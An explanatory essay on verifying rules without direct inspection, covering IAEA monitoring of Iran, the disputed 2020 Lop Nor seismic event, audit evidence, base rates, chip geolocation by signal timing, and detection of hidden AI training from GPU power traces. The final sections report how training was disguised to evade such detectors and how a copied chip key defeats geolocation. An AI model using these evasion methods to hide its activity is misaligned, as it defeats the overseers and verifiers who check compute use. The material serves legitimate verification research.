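# Oversight from indirect evidence when inspection is impossible

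## What it means to oversee something that cannot be inspected

Oversight from indirect evidence means judging whether someone follows a rule when nobody can examine the thing the rule covers. Arms inspectors, auditors and tax offices have long done some of this, and people who check AI systems now do a lot of it. The overseer relies on outward signs such as heat, traffic, paperwork, statistics and answers to questions. How much such evidence can establish depends on the question. Iran's enriched uranium is a good first case because the overseer had close access to it for years and then lost that access.

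The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, checks that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. Before June 2025 its inspectors could quantify Iran's uranium stock because they visited Iranian facilities almost daily, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran*, a February 2026 report to the agency's board, estimates that Iran had 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium on 13 June 2025. Of this, 440.9 kg was enriched to up to 60% uranium-235; weapons-grade material is around 90%. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of the 60% material, and for the other 8 kg the agency relied on Iran's own information and the plants' past operating records. The 60% material would be enough for ten weapons if Iran enriched it further, according to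 an IAEA yardstick cited in Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*.

Even then, the agency could weigh Iran's uranium but could not say how many centrifuges Iran had to enrich it, because Iran had kept inspectors out of its centrifuge workshops since February 2021.

Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, the United States joined on 22 June, and by the end of the month the IAEA had withdrawn its inspectors. They later returned to nearly all the facilities that had not been bombed, but they have not entered any of the bombed ones. After the United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, access shrank to the Bushehr nuclear power plant. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026), which covers the IAEA board's November meeting, reports that Bushehr was still the only place inspectors had visited in the latest quarter. For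 comparison, the agency aims to detect the diversion of one "significant quantity" of highly enriched uranium, roughly a bomb's worth, within a month.

In the meantime, the agency has relied on commercial satellite imagery. On 6 February 2026 it told Iran that it had seen regular vehicle traffic around the entrance to the tunnel complex at Isfahan, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60%. It did not say what the vehicles were doing, and it asked for access to check the inventory. The IAEA could also see activity at other bombed sites, including Natanz and Fordow, but wrote that it could not confirm the nature or purpose of that activity without access.

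The same kind of satellite image can show whether a roof has fallen in, though not what is in a tunnel. The IAEA's June report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), describes how the agency used such images to see damage to the entrance buildings of the enrichment plant at Natanz on 3 March. On 29 March it saw severe damage to the heavy water plant at Khondab, two days after the attack that Iran had reported there.

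On 13 November 2026 the agency circulated a further report, in which Rafael Grossi, its director general, wrote that it is "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of declared material from peaceful use, as The Business Times quotes him. It is easy to hear an accusation in that double negative, and there isn't one. The agency has not reported that Iran moved the uranium to a weapons programme. It has reported that the checks which would normally rule this out have not taken place. That is an absence of assurance, and treating it as proof of diversion would be a plain mistake. (Treating it as a clean bill of health would be the same mistake the other way round.)

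Grossi has leaned towards the reassuring reading. *国际原子能机构认为铀浓缩储备仍在伊朗核设施内* (2026), published in July by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, draws on an interview in which he said that satellite images had shown no major movement and that there was good reason to think the material was still where inspectors last saw it. He added that inspectors would have to return to the sites to confirm this, which shows that an overseer can have reasons to believe something and still be unable to certify it.

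Nothing published after 13 November has changed this. Asharq Al-Awsat's *معهد أميركي يرصد منشأة إيرانية محصنة تحت الأرض قيد البناء السريع* (2026) reports that on 18 November Grossi told reporters the agency could not say where the material was or what had happened to it. It also reports that the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, had spotted a fortified site in satellite images, being built unusually fast inside a mountain at Behjatabad, between Isfahan and Natanz. The institute thought the site might be for missiles or other weapons and could not rule out a nuclear purpose. The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026) reports that on 29 November Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the agency could not demand inspections while it declined to condemn the strikes.

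Direct access means examining the thing itself, such as by entering the tunnel, opening the books or reading the files. Indirect evidence is anything the overseer observes outside the thing and uses to infer its state. A signature is a measurable effect that one activity produces and its innocent alternatives rarely do. For example, an underground nuclear explosion sends out seismic waves that differ from an earthquake's. A pattern is a regularity that shows only across many records. One expense claim for £99 is unremarkable, but four hundred of them in a firm where managers must approve anything over £100 are probably not a coincidence. Traffic at a tunnel mouth is indirect evidence but a poor signature, because people drive to damaged tunnels for many reasons.

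An overseer can also use the overseen party's declarations about itself, but a declaration that nobody has checked provides little more than a question to ask. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but the bombing started that day and they never got there. According to Cyprus Mail's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant* (2026), the IAEA still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

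### Why inspection fails

Iran refuses inspections that the overseer has a legal right to carry out. In other cases, the obstacle is secrecy that both sides accept as legitimate. An inspector who took a nuclear warhead apart to confirm that it was real would learn how to build one, so no state allows it. A company that lets outsiders copy the weights of its AI model (the numbers, learned in training, that determine how the model behaves) has given away its product.

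Law and privacy can also prevent inspection, because it would often expose people who are not under suspicion. To find the few customers planning a fraud, an AI company would have to read every customer's conversations. Volume can also make full inspection impossible. Customs officers at a large port cannot open every container, even though they are allowed to open any of them.

The last obstacle is unusual because the overseer has full access to the object but no method for interpreting it. A neural network is the standard example. Its developer can print out every one of its billions of weights, but nobody can yet reliably tell from them whether the model would deceive its users.

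The way around an obstacle to inspection depends on the obstacle. If there is too much to inspect, the overseer can inspect a random sample and reason from it to the rest. If the problem is secrecy, the two sides can sometimes agree on an inspection that answers one question and reveals nothing more. If the other side refuses inspection, the overseer has only diplomacy and whatever it can observe from outside. And if the problem is a neural network that nobody can read, more access does not help until somebody invents a better way of reading it. In practice, these obstacles also overlap. Iran's refusal, for example, is partly about secrets. The Business Times reports that Iran told the agency that a US reward of $20 million for information on its nuclear work could draw inspectors into spying. Iran has also accused the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover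 for military strikes.

### How auditors rank evidence

Financial auditors have faced this problem for longer than most. They give an opinion on accounts that summarize far more transactions than they could examine, and the company that prepared the accounts pays them. Their standards rank kinds of evidence by reliability, and the ranking is useful in other fields. The two relevant standards are International Standard on Auditing 500, which auditors in most of the world follow in some form, and AS 1105, which the US audit regulator applies to audits of listed companies.

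Both standards rank evidence in much the same way. Evidence from a knowledgeable source independent of the company is more reliable than evidence from inside it. Inside evidence becomes more reliable if the company's own controls work well. Original documents are more reliable than copies. Evidence the auditor obtains directly is more reliable than evidence obtained indirectly or, the international standard adds, by inference. In that standard's example, watching a company's staff carry out a control is more reliable than asking them whether they do.

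The auditing standards present these rules as generalisations with exceptions. For example, an outside source may be independent but know little about the subject. The draft revision of the international standard, released for comment in 2022, also requires the auditor to consider attributes such as accuracy, completeness, authenticity, bias and credibility, wherever the information came from.

In this ranking, an inspector's weighing of a uranium cylinder is at the top, and Iran's declaration is near the bottom because it comes from the party under scrutiny. The satellite picture scores well on independence, since Iran did not supply it and the agency's own analysts examined it. But it shows only a road, and the agency has to draw conclusions about the uranium by inference, which lowers the picture's rank. Overseers who ask only whether they obtained the evidence themselves will overrate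 it. They also have to ask how many steps of inference lie between the observation and the conclusion.

Audit evidence must be sufficient, which is a matter of quantity, and appropriate, meaning relevant to the claim and reliable. Auditors need less evidence when its quality is high and more when the risk of error is higher. Under AS 1105, however, collecting more evidence of the same poor kind cannot make up for its quality. A thousand more photographs of the tunnel entrance might settle how many vehicles came and on which days, a claim for which they are appropriate evidence, but they would not show what the tunnel contains. An auditor who cannot get sufficient appropriate evidence has to say so in the opinion, and the IAEA's November wording serves much the same purpose.

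### What a reading is worth

The auditing standards rank evidence by quality, but they do not quantify how much a particular reading should change anyone's opinion. The overseer needs a little probability theory to work that out.

Suppose an overseer runs a test on many cases and the test flags some of them. The detection rate is the share of real violations that the test flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of innocent cases that it flags. These are separate numbers, though people often treat them as two ends of one scale. If a test flags everything, for example, both rates are 100%. The base rate is how common violations are among the cases before testing. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a given result is if there is a violation than if there is none. For a flag, it is the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate.

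These fit together in one rule, a form of Bayes' theorem:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds are another way of writing a probability. A 1% chance is odds of 1 to 99. The prior odds are the odds before the reading, and the posterior odds are the odds after it.

Even when a test has a detection rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, a flagged case is probably not a violation if the base rate is 1%. The likelihood ratio of a flag is 95 divided by 5, which is 19. The prior odds are 1 to 99, so the posterior odds are 19 to 99, and the probability that a flagged case is a real violation is 19 out of 118, or about 16%.

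Even if the test performs at its stated accuracy, about five out of six accusations would fall on innocent parties. Among 10,000 cases there are 100 violations, of which the test flags 95. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 innocent cases, or 495. Only 95 of the 590 flags are correct, which is about 16%, while most people expect something closer to 95%.

The flag was still informative. It raised the probability of a violation from 1% to 16%, which is enough to justify a closer look but not punishment. An unflagged case is very probably innocent, since only 5 of the 9,410 unflagged cases are violations, or about one in 1,900. These results depend heavily on the base rate. If one case in ten were a violation, about 68% of the flags from a test with the same error rates would be correct. Where violations are rare, reducing false alarms makes flags much more reliable than catching the last few violators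 does. In the original example, raising detection from 95% to 100% increases the probability that a flagged case is a violation from 16% to about 17%, whereas cutting false alarms from 5% to 1% increases it to 49%.

Nobody can do this calculation properly for Iran. Too few enrichment programmes have been bombed to provide a base rate, and no one has counted how often vehicles visit tunnels from which uranium has or hasn't gone missing. The rule is still useful because applying it means asking how much more likely each piece of evidence is if the violation happened than if it did not.

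Iran's refusal to admit inspectors is probably weak evidence that it diverted uranium, with a likelihood ratio not far above 1, though many people treat it as damning. A state that had diverted its uranium would surely keep inspectors out, but so might a state that had diverted nothing, if two enemies had bombed it twice in nine months and it expected more attacks. The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* reports that Iran told the agency talks on inspections could not resume under continuing American threats. The refusal is weak evidence even if that was not Iran's real reason.

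The reassuring evidence has the same weakness. Satellite images have shown no major movement, as one would expect if the uranium stayed put, but a quiet transfer could plausibly also leave no trace that an analyst would call major. The 60% material weighs about half as much as a small car, excluding its containers, and a commercial satellite does not photograph one tunnel around the clock. Grossi's belief that the material is still there seems to rest mostly on where his inspectors last saw it, and the images since then have added little.

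## Choosing a trace the activity cannot avoid leaving

The IAEA can learn little from the vehicles at Isfahan because a vehicle could be at a tunnel for almost any reason. An overseer who cannot get inside does better to start with the forbidden activity and work out what traces it must leave outside.

Even before that, the overseer has to turn a worry into a claim that an observation could contradict. "China may be cheating on nuclear tests" is a worry. "China set off a nuclear explosion of at least 500 tonnes near Lop Nor on 22 June 2020" is a claim, and a good enough set of seismometers could show it to be false. (The tonnes are the weight of TNT that would release the same energy.)

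Rewriting a rule as a claim about a detectable trace usually leaves out part of the rule. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans nuclear explosions of any size. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, writes that the treaty's negotiators all understood this to cover any self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction. Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, a study for the Washington think tank CSIS, object that the treaty contains no agreed definition and that the line is in practice more political than technical. On either reading, the ban covers explosions of almost zero yield, which are too small for any seismic network to detect. An overseer who finds no sign of a 500-tonne explosion has settled the claim about 500 tonnes, but hasn't ruled out much smaller explosions that the treaty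 also bans.

Once the overseer has a claim to check, it can list what the activity physically involves. For an underground nuclear test, somebody has to dig a tunnel or shaft and run cables into it. The device then releases its energy in about a millionth of a second, vaporising the nearest rock and pushing the rest outward. It also produces radioactive gases. Each of these could serve as a signature, but some are much better than others.

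The most important property of a good signature is that nobody can commit the violation without producing it. Digging is almost unavoidable for a secret nuclear test, and satellites can see it, but it doesn't distinguish a violation from permitted work. SWP's *China’s Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), from a Berlin foreign policy institute, lists boreholes, tunnels and diagnostic cabling at Lop Nor but acknowledges that similar construction is visible at the American and Russian test sites. The United States has carried out 34 permitted experiments in Nevada since 1992 that stop short of a self-sustaining chain reaction, and those need tunnels too. AI data centres pose the same difficulty because their chips must draw power whether the work is permitted or prohibited.

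Radioactive gas is much more distinctive, but it may stay underground, and the overseer needs a signature that can be observed from outside.

Seismic waves do better on both counts. An underground explosion inevitably shakes the surrounding rock, and the waves travel for hundreds or thousands of kilometres. The same rock also transmits waves in much the same way from one decade to the next, so old recordings remain useful. Testing can disturb this stability, however. Starr (2026) reports in *North Korea Stopped Nuclear Testing in 2017* that the country's tests have triggered nearly 1,400 earthquakes since it stopped testing. Analysts watching for a new test have to distinguish it from these earthquakes.

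Finally, the signature should be hard for a violator to disguise as innocent activity, and innocent activity should not produce it. Seismic monitoring, for example, depends on how well an analyst can tell an explosion from an earthquake.

### Why explosions and earthquakes shake the ground differently

An explosion pushes on the surrounding rock in every direction. The push travels away as a compressional wave, or P wave, in which the ground moves back and forth along the direction of travel. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slip past each other along a fault. This sends out strong shear waves, or S waves, in which the ground moves at right angles to the direction of travel. P waves are faster and reach a seismometer first, so an analyst can measure the two separately.

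For simple slip on a fault, theory gives the relative size of the strongest waves of each kind:

S amplitude ÷ P amplitude ≈ (P speed ÷ S speed)³

In most hard rock, P waves travel about 1.73 times as fast as S waves, so an earthquake's S waves are about five times larger than its P waves. A perfectly round explosion in perfectly uniform rock would make no S waves. Real explosions make some because layers and cracks convert part of the push into shear, and because the blast can release strain already stored in the rock. Seismologists therefore look for an unusually high ratio of P to S rather than an absence of S. At distances of a few hundred kilometres, they find that high-frequency waves best separate explosions from earthquakes.

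The other classic test compares two magnitudes. Body-wave magnitude measures P waves that pass through the Earth's interior, at about one vibration a second. Surface-wave magnitude measures waves that travel along the surface, with about twenty seconds between crests. A sizeable fault rupture spreads over kilometres and lasts for seconds, which produces stronger surface waves, whereas an explosion is small and over almost at once. An explosion therefore tends to have a lower surface-wave magnitude than an earthquake with the same body-wave magnitude. The difference is often around a whole unit, which means waves ten times smaller because magnitude scales are logarithmic.

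Large events give analysts plenty of evidence. On 27 February 2022, a tremor with a body-wave magnitude of 4.8 struck close to the Lop Nor test site, so analysts might well have suspected a nuclear test. In *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor Earthquake*, Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk (2022) compared the tremor's waves with older recordings and found that they resembled those from the region's earlier earthquakes more closely than those from its past nuclear tests.

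Small events are much harder to identify. The magnitude comparison fails first, because the slow surface waves from a magnitude 3 tremor are too faint to pick out of the background a few hundred kilometres away, which leaves no second magnitude to compare. Small earthquakes also break small patches of fault in a fraction of a second, so they are more like explosions in the property this test relies on.

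The P-to-S ratio remains usable for longer, but it needs several stations because earthquakes radiate unevenly. At 45 degrees to the fault, P waves are strongest and S waves, in theory, vanish. A station in one of these directions records what looks like an explosion, and only stations elsewhere can reveal the mistake. Few stations detect small events, so this check is often impossible.

There are also far more innocent events at this size. Earthquakes become roughly ten times as common with each unit drop in magnitude, so for every one of magnitude 4 or more there are about eighteen of magnitude 2.75 or more. Quarries and mines also set off blasts, and a method that distinguishes explosions from earthquakes cannot rule these out, because they are explosions.

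A much larger earthquake can also hide an explosion if the explosion's faint waves reach a station while the ground there is still shaking.

### The signal of 22 June 2020

These issues arose in an unresolved dispute between the United States and China. On 6 February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, accused China of conducting a nuclear explosive test on 22 June 2020 and muffling the blast to hide it. Liang notes that the United States had never directly accused China of breaking its obligations as a signatory of the test-ban treaty before. China called the charge groundless and said the United States was inventing a pretext to resume its own tests.

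The treaty's organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, runs a worldwide monitoring network of 307 stations out of a planned 337. Its head, Robert Floyd, replied to DiNanno within hours. In *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*, Floyd (2026) wrote that the network had detected no event "consistent with the characteristics of a nuclear weapon test explosion" at that time, and that more detailed analysis had not changed this. China's ambassador in Vienna, Li Song, soon cited the statement to reject the American charge, in an interview published by the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026).

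*U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (Brumfiel, 2026) reports a talk on 17 February by Christopher Yeaw, a US assistant secretary of state. Yeaw said that a seismic station in Kazakhstan, about 720 km from Lop Nor, had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event, and that there was "very little possibility" that it was anything but a single explosion. He declined to say whether the United States had intelligence beyond the public seismic readings.

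That same day the CTBTO (2026) published a second statement saying that its network had detected two very small events, 12 seconds apart, at 09:18 Universal Time on 22 June 2020. Both were far below about 500 tonnes, the size at which the network can identify a nuclear test, and the data alone could not establish their cause with confidence.

The two statements can just about both be true, though the first was badly worded. "No event consistent with a nuclear test" sounds as if the organisation had looked and found something else, which is how the Chinese ambassador used it. The organisation could support only the claim that it had recorded something too small to classify. *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (Osugi, 2026) finds it unclear why Floyd did not mention the two events the first time.

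Floyd had promised even more a few months earlier, saying in *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (2025) that the network "can and will detect any nuclear weapon test explosion anywhere on the planet". His later account is more credible. By April 2026, according to the Kurdish outlet Rudaw, he was telling reporters that his organisation was "way less confident" below 500 tonnes.

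A rule of thumb for explosions in hard rock shows how far below the threshold the signal was. If m is the body-wave magnitude and Y is the yield in thousands of tonnes, then

m ≈ 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀ Y

A yield of 500 tonnes gives a magnitude of about 4.2, and a magnitude of 2.75 corresponds to about 5 tonnes. This fits the range of 3 to 15 tonnes that Osugi attributes to NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that monitors nuclear tests. The waves at 2.75 are about 30 times smaller than at the 500-tonne threshold. *A Nuclear Test in China, Maybe* (Dengler, 2026) gives magnitudes of 4.9 to 6.5 for the ten tests that China held at Lop Nor between 1990 and 1996, so even the weakest of them shook the ground about 140 times as hard as a magnitude 2.75 event. If China muffled the blast, the true yield could have been much larger than the signal suggests. But nobody can tell from the signal how much a blast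 was muffled, so an allegation of muffling can make almost any small tremor fit a sizeable test.

The location is no more certain. Osugi puts the CTBTO's two points well over 100 km from the test site, and their coordinates are nearly 60 km apart. The station at Makanchi, in Kazakhstan, is a cluster of sensors that can estimate a wave's direction from the order in which the wave reaches them. But at 720 km, a five-degree error in direction moves the estimated source sideways by about 63 km.

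NORSAR examined the signal independently and published its findings on 19 February. According to Liang, it found that the P waves were strong compared with the S waves, which can point to an explosion. NORSAR added that natural earthquakes can produce the same pattern, especially when the data come from one good station, and that it "cannot confirm or refute" the allegation. Uneven radiation is again the problem, because nobody can use one station to tell an explosion from an earthquake whose fault lies at the wrong angle.

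Satellite images did not help much either. Rodgers and Bermudez compared commercial images of the site's northern tunnel area from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant change, but two images three months apart are weak evidence either way. Rodgers and Bermudez point out that the site is large, so a test could have taken place elsewhere on it, and that a test in the tunnel area might have left nothing visible from above.

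They also searched public earthquake databases and found no event at the site that day, only a magnitude 4.1 earthquake about 200 km away at 6:38 p.m. local time. Their article quotes only Floyd's first statement, and the 09:18 signal shows that finding no event in the databases was weak evidence that none had occurred. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, estimates that the CTBTO's own reviewed catalogue for the region is complete only down to about magnitude 4.0, so a real event of magnitude 2.75 could easily be missing from it.

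### Later analyses

Kitov reanalyzed the network's raw data with a more sensitive method. The usual detector looks for a sudden rise in energy and ignores the shape of the wave. Kitov used 76 known events in the area as templates and searched for fainter signals with similar shapes, which he says can lower the detection threshold about tenfold. He found 30 events for 21 to 23 June 2020, 12 of them on 22 June and another 12 the day before. He suspects that most were mine blasts and other industrial activity, because 20 of the 30 fell between 06:00 and 15:00 Universal Time.

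A computer found these events and no analyst has reviewed them, so some may not be real. Kitov also does not match any of them to the 09:18 signal. But his results suggest 22 June was a fairly ordinary day, and the signal falls within the busy hours. Together, these are a modest reason to keep mine blasting as a possible explanation.

By August some analysts leaned towards the American side. SWP argues that two signals 12 seconds apart match neither natural earthquakes nor typical mine blasts. It reads the first as a muffled nuclear explosion beneath the test site and the second as the collapse of the resulting cavity. But the cavity would collapse at the site of the explosion, and the CTBTO's two locations are nearly 60 km apart. The coordinates may be inaccurate because the signals were so faint, but then it is hard to see what places the source beneath the test site.

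SWP's argument from size is even weaker. It puts the apparent yield at 10 tonnes, raises that to hundreds of tonnes to allow for muffling, and then says that an explosion that large would hardly be a permitted experiment. This is circular, because allowing for muffling already assumes that there was something to hide. Without that assumption, 10 tonnes is an unremarkable charge for a mine. SWP also counts Beijing's lack of a convincing alternative explanation as evidence against it. I don't think that adds much, because a government that had done nothing might also be unable to explain a faint tremor from nearly six years earlier. To its credit, SWP says plainly that the evidence remains inconclusive.

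Even if better data proved that there was an explosion, that would not prove it was nuclear, because chemical explosives of the same energy shake the ground in nearly the same way. Radioactive gas could have shown that it was nuclear, but Osugi notes that nobody has announced detecting any. It is too late to look now, because xenon-133, one of the gases that monitors look for, loses half its radioactivity about every five days.

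More sensitive instruments can therefore solve only part of the problem. Liang cites a 2020 report from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, which found that templates from known test sites might let the network detect explosions of a few tons or less. At Lop Nor, though, the network did detect something, and the dispute is about what it was. In a speech in Geneva on 23 February, *Statement from Dr. Robert Floyd* (2026), Floyd conceded that today's technology cannot confidently determine the origin of everything the network records, and said that the network was never meant to stand alone. The treaty adds consultations, confidence-building measures and on-site inspections, but none of these can start until nine more states ratify it.

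Meanwhile, the United States is trying to improve the signature. On 30 September 2026 it set off chemical explosives underground in an experiment that the Energy Department said would help it detect low-yield nuclear explosions, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026). Rodgers and Bermudez suggest that similar experiments between 2021 and 2023 might explain why Washington became much more definite about 2020. That is a guess, and the United States has published nothing that would let outsiders test it.

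### Fitting the rule to the trace

Governments have argued about how to live with this uncertainty since the early Cold War. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests, but seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. Inspectors could visit the site of a suspicious tremor, but they might also spy. According to War on the Rocks, Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Both figures were political judgements about how much doubt each government could tolerate, and neither came from a seismologist.

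Some invented numbers show what was at stake. Suppose that a country has 100 ambiguous tremors a year, one of them a secret test, and that inspectors choose which to visit at random. Three visits have a 3% chance of finding the test and seven visits have a 7% chance. If better seismology cuts the ambiguous tremors to 10, the chances become 30% and 70%. In this example, even the smaller quota with the better signature beats the larger quota with the worse one by a wide margin. (A real inspector would pick the most suspicious tremors, and a state might be deterred by much less than a 30% risk.)

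The negotiators never agreed, and the treaty they signed later in 1963 allowed underground tests. It banned tests only in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which the two sides could monitor without entering each other's territory. Rodgers and Bermudez suggest a similar compromise today if Washington insists on testing: an agreement that permits very small tests, perhaps below 500 tonnes, under transparent monitoring. The ban would then cover only tests that the network can check for. But this would give up part of a ban that 187 states have signed, and Liang, drawing on a 2012 report by the US National Academies, notes that even explosions under 100 tons can help a state develop some low-yield weapons.

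Treaties can also protect a trace by prohibiting efforts to hide it. In the SALT agreements of 1972, which limited missiles and missile defences, the United States and the Soviet Union each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites and other remote means of verification, or to use deliberate concealment that impeded verification. During flight tests, missiles radioed back data on their performance. The other side could listen in, but the tester could encrypt the data. The SALT II treaty of 1979, which never entered into force, prohibited such encryption wherever it would impede verification.

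Seismic monitoring depends on similar cooperation, because detecting small events requires nearby stations, and the nearest ones may be on the territory of the state under suspicion. According to PISM (2026), a Polish foreign policy institute, the State Department said in its 2020 report that China was blocking the CTBTO's access to its seismic sensors. If that is right, it weakens the network where nearby stations are most needed, whatever happened on 22 June.

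### When physics rules out the alternative

Explosions tend to have higher seismic P-to-S ratios than earthquakes, but the ranges overlap, so an overseer can only judge from the ratio which is more likely. An overseer can be more certain when a physical law prevents a violator from producing an innocent-looking reading. Checking the location of AI chips is one such case.

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China and worries that buyers in other countries pass them on. Suppose that a company declares that a particular chip is in Singapore. A trusted server in Singapore sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key built into its hardware, and the server times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply that takes t seconds puts a limit on the distance d:

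d ≤ c × t ÷ 2

Here c is the speed of light, about 300,000 km a second, and dividing by two accounts for the round trip. If the reply takes 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 km away. Hainan and the Chinese mainland are more than 1,900 km from Singapore, so the chip is not in either. This test requires no estimate of a false-alarm rate and no library of past cases.

Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, and routers and the chip itself add delays. These delays can only make the chip seem further away than it is, so the limit still holds. An overseer could assume fibre speed and tighten the limit to 400 km, but would be relying on the operator not having a faster link, such as a radio relay.

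A slow reply, however, reveals little about where a chip is. A reply that takes 40 milliseconds shows only that the chip is within 6,000 km, a range that includes both Singapore and Beijing, and an honest operator with a congested connection could easily be that slow. The test can therefore show that a chip is outside China, but not that it is inside.

A fast reply locates only the device that holds the key. If a smuggler copied the key out of the chip, a cheap computer in Singapore could answer for a chip in Shenzhen. The server also has to be where the overseer thinks it is. And because somebody could fly the chip elsewhere after a test, the server has to repeat the test for as long as the location matters.

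## Recording what permitted activity looks like and setting the alarm

The speed of light is a fixed limit that an overseer can use without recording anything first, but most signatures have no such limit. For those, the overseer has to record what permitted activity looks like and decide how far a new reading may differ from it before an alarm goes off. Seismologists could compare a tremor near Lop Nor with decades of earlier recordings. Researchers are only now making such recordings for AI chips.

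Inspectors mostly want to know whether a graphics processor, or GPU (the type of chip that does most AI work), is training a model or only serving one, which means answering users' requests with an existing model. An international agreement might let a data centre serve models but forbid it to train new ones. Inspectors could find out by reading the code and data on the chips, but they would also see the company's model and its customers' requests. They could instead clamp a sensor around the chip's power cable and record the current. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, list sensors like this as one of six possible layers of verification, and warn that many of the technologies involved have not yet been built or stress-tested.

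### Why training and serving draw current differently

When a chip serves a model, the input passes forward through the model's layers to produce an answer. A training step begins with the same forward pass, then uses a backward pass to work out how each weight should change, and finally updates the weights. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) points out that the backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training on a given amount of text takes about three times as much energy as serving it.

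An overseer with a clamp can't use that ratio directly, because the current doesn't show how much text the chip has processed. A chip that trained on a third as much text would use about the same energy. The way the current changes over time is more useful. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, found that the weight update is the clearest sign of training. They expect its speed to depend on how fast the chip can move data to and from memory, which leaves the arithmetic units less busy and causes a brief, deep dip in power.

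Serving a model produces several patterns of hardware use, and an overseer who recorded only one of them would have a poor idea of what permitted activity looks like. Reading a user's prompt, called prefill, keeps the arithmetic units busy, while writing the answer piece by piece, called decode, mostly keeps the memory busy. Requests also tend to arrive in bursts, so the load can swing between idle and nearly full, as *AI Load Dynamics* (2025) describes.

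### Two ways to build the detector

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes two broad designs. In one, the overseer collects labelled examples of permitted and forbidden work, including forbidden work disguised in whatever ways it can think of, and trains a classifier to sort new readings as permitted or forbidden. In the other, the overseer records only the work the operator has declared and flags anything that looks different.

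Most of the experiments so far have used classifiers. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe to the power supply of one NVIDIA H200, a data-centre GPU, and made 930 five-second recordings. These covered seventeen language models, each recorded during both training and serving, and twenty-five jobs unrelated to AI, including an idle chip. Their classifier is a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. When they tested it on models they had not used to fit it, it correctly sorted 97% of the recordings into training, serving and other work.

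They then disguised training as serving in four ways, which slowed the training by 28% to 69%. They tested the classifier on each disguise after fitting it to examples of the other three. It caught at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises, but only 48% to 88% under the other. Adding a rule that detects the dip during the weight update raised this to at least 98%. However, Gargiulo and Kulp wrote the rule for the disguise that the classifier had caught least often, so the higher figure is a poor guide to how well the classifier would detect an untested disguise.

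Rahman and Tajdari had much more varied data, from 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU. They used nine readings that the chip reports once a second, such as its power, temperature and memory use. Their classifier judged the recordings in short stretches, or windows, of 30 seconds. It was right 98.2% of the time and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the windows without training. They also spent five rounds inventing ways to disguise training and then refitting the classifier. It caught every disguise once it had examples of it, but detection of unfamiliar ones fell as low as 43% when the person designing the disguise could study how the classifier worked.

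The two sets of results are less alike than their accuracy figures suggest, because the clamp belongs to the overseer, while Rahman and Tajdari's readings come from software that the operator may control. Rahman and Tajdari say their method needs hardware that would stop the operator from forging the readings. In the auditors' terms, the readings are evidence from inside a company whose controls nobody has yet shown to work.

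False alarms from a 3% rate also add up when the overseer watches continuously. An hour contains 120 half-minute windows, so a chip doing only permitted work would be flagged between three and four times an hour on average.

### Testing a signature check

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) calls the design that learns only the declared work a "signature check". Kimpson found no earlier test of a signature check that used sensors outside the chip, so the study recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200 over several days and cut it into five-second windows. The declared work was decode, prefill and idling. The recordings also included undisguised training, training disguised in five ways, and work unrelated to AI.

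A computer reduced each window to 25 numbers that describe the rhythm of the current but not its overall size. Kimpson then fitted a model called an isolation forest to the declared work alone. Each tree in the forest repeatedly picks one of the numbers and splits the windows at a random value. An unusual window takes fewer splits to separate from the rest than one that resembles many others. The fewer splits a new window needs, the higher its score, so a high score means the window is unlike the declared work.

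The overseer still needs to choose the score above which the alarm goes off. Kimpson scored 340 windows of declared work from a separate day, half decode and half idle, and set the threshold at the 95th percentile, so 5% of those windows (17) score above it. The separate day matters because a model tends to give lower scores to the recordings it was fitted to than to new ones, so a threshold based on those recordings would be too low.

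The check flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained hidden training, excluding those that caught only part of a training step, although Kimpson had fitted it without any examples of training. For continuous monitoring, Kimpson scored a new five-second window every second and raised an alarm when three of the last five were over the threshold. If the windows were independent, this rule would reduce a 5% chance of a false flag to about 0.1%. The protection is weaker here because the windows overlap, so a single odd second appears in five of them.

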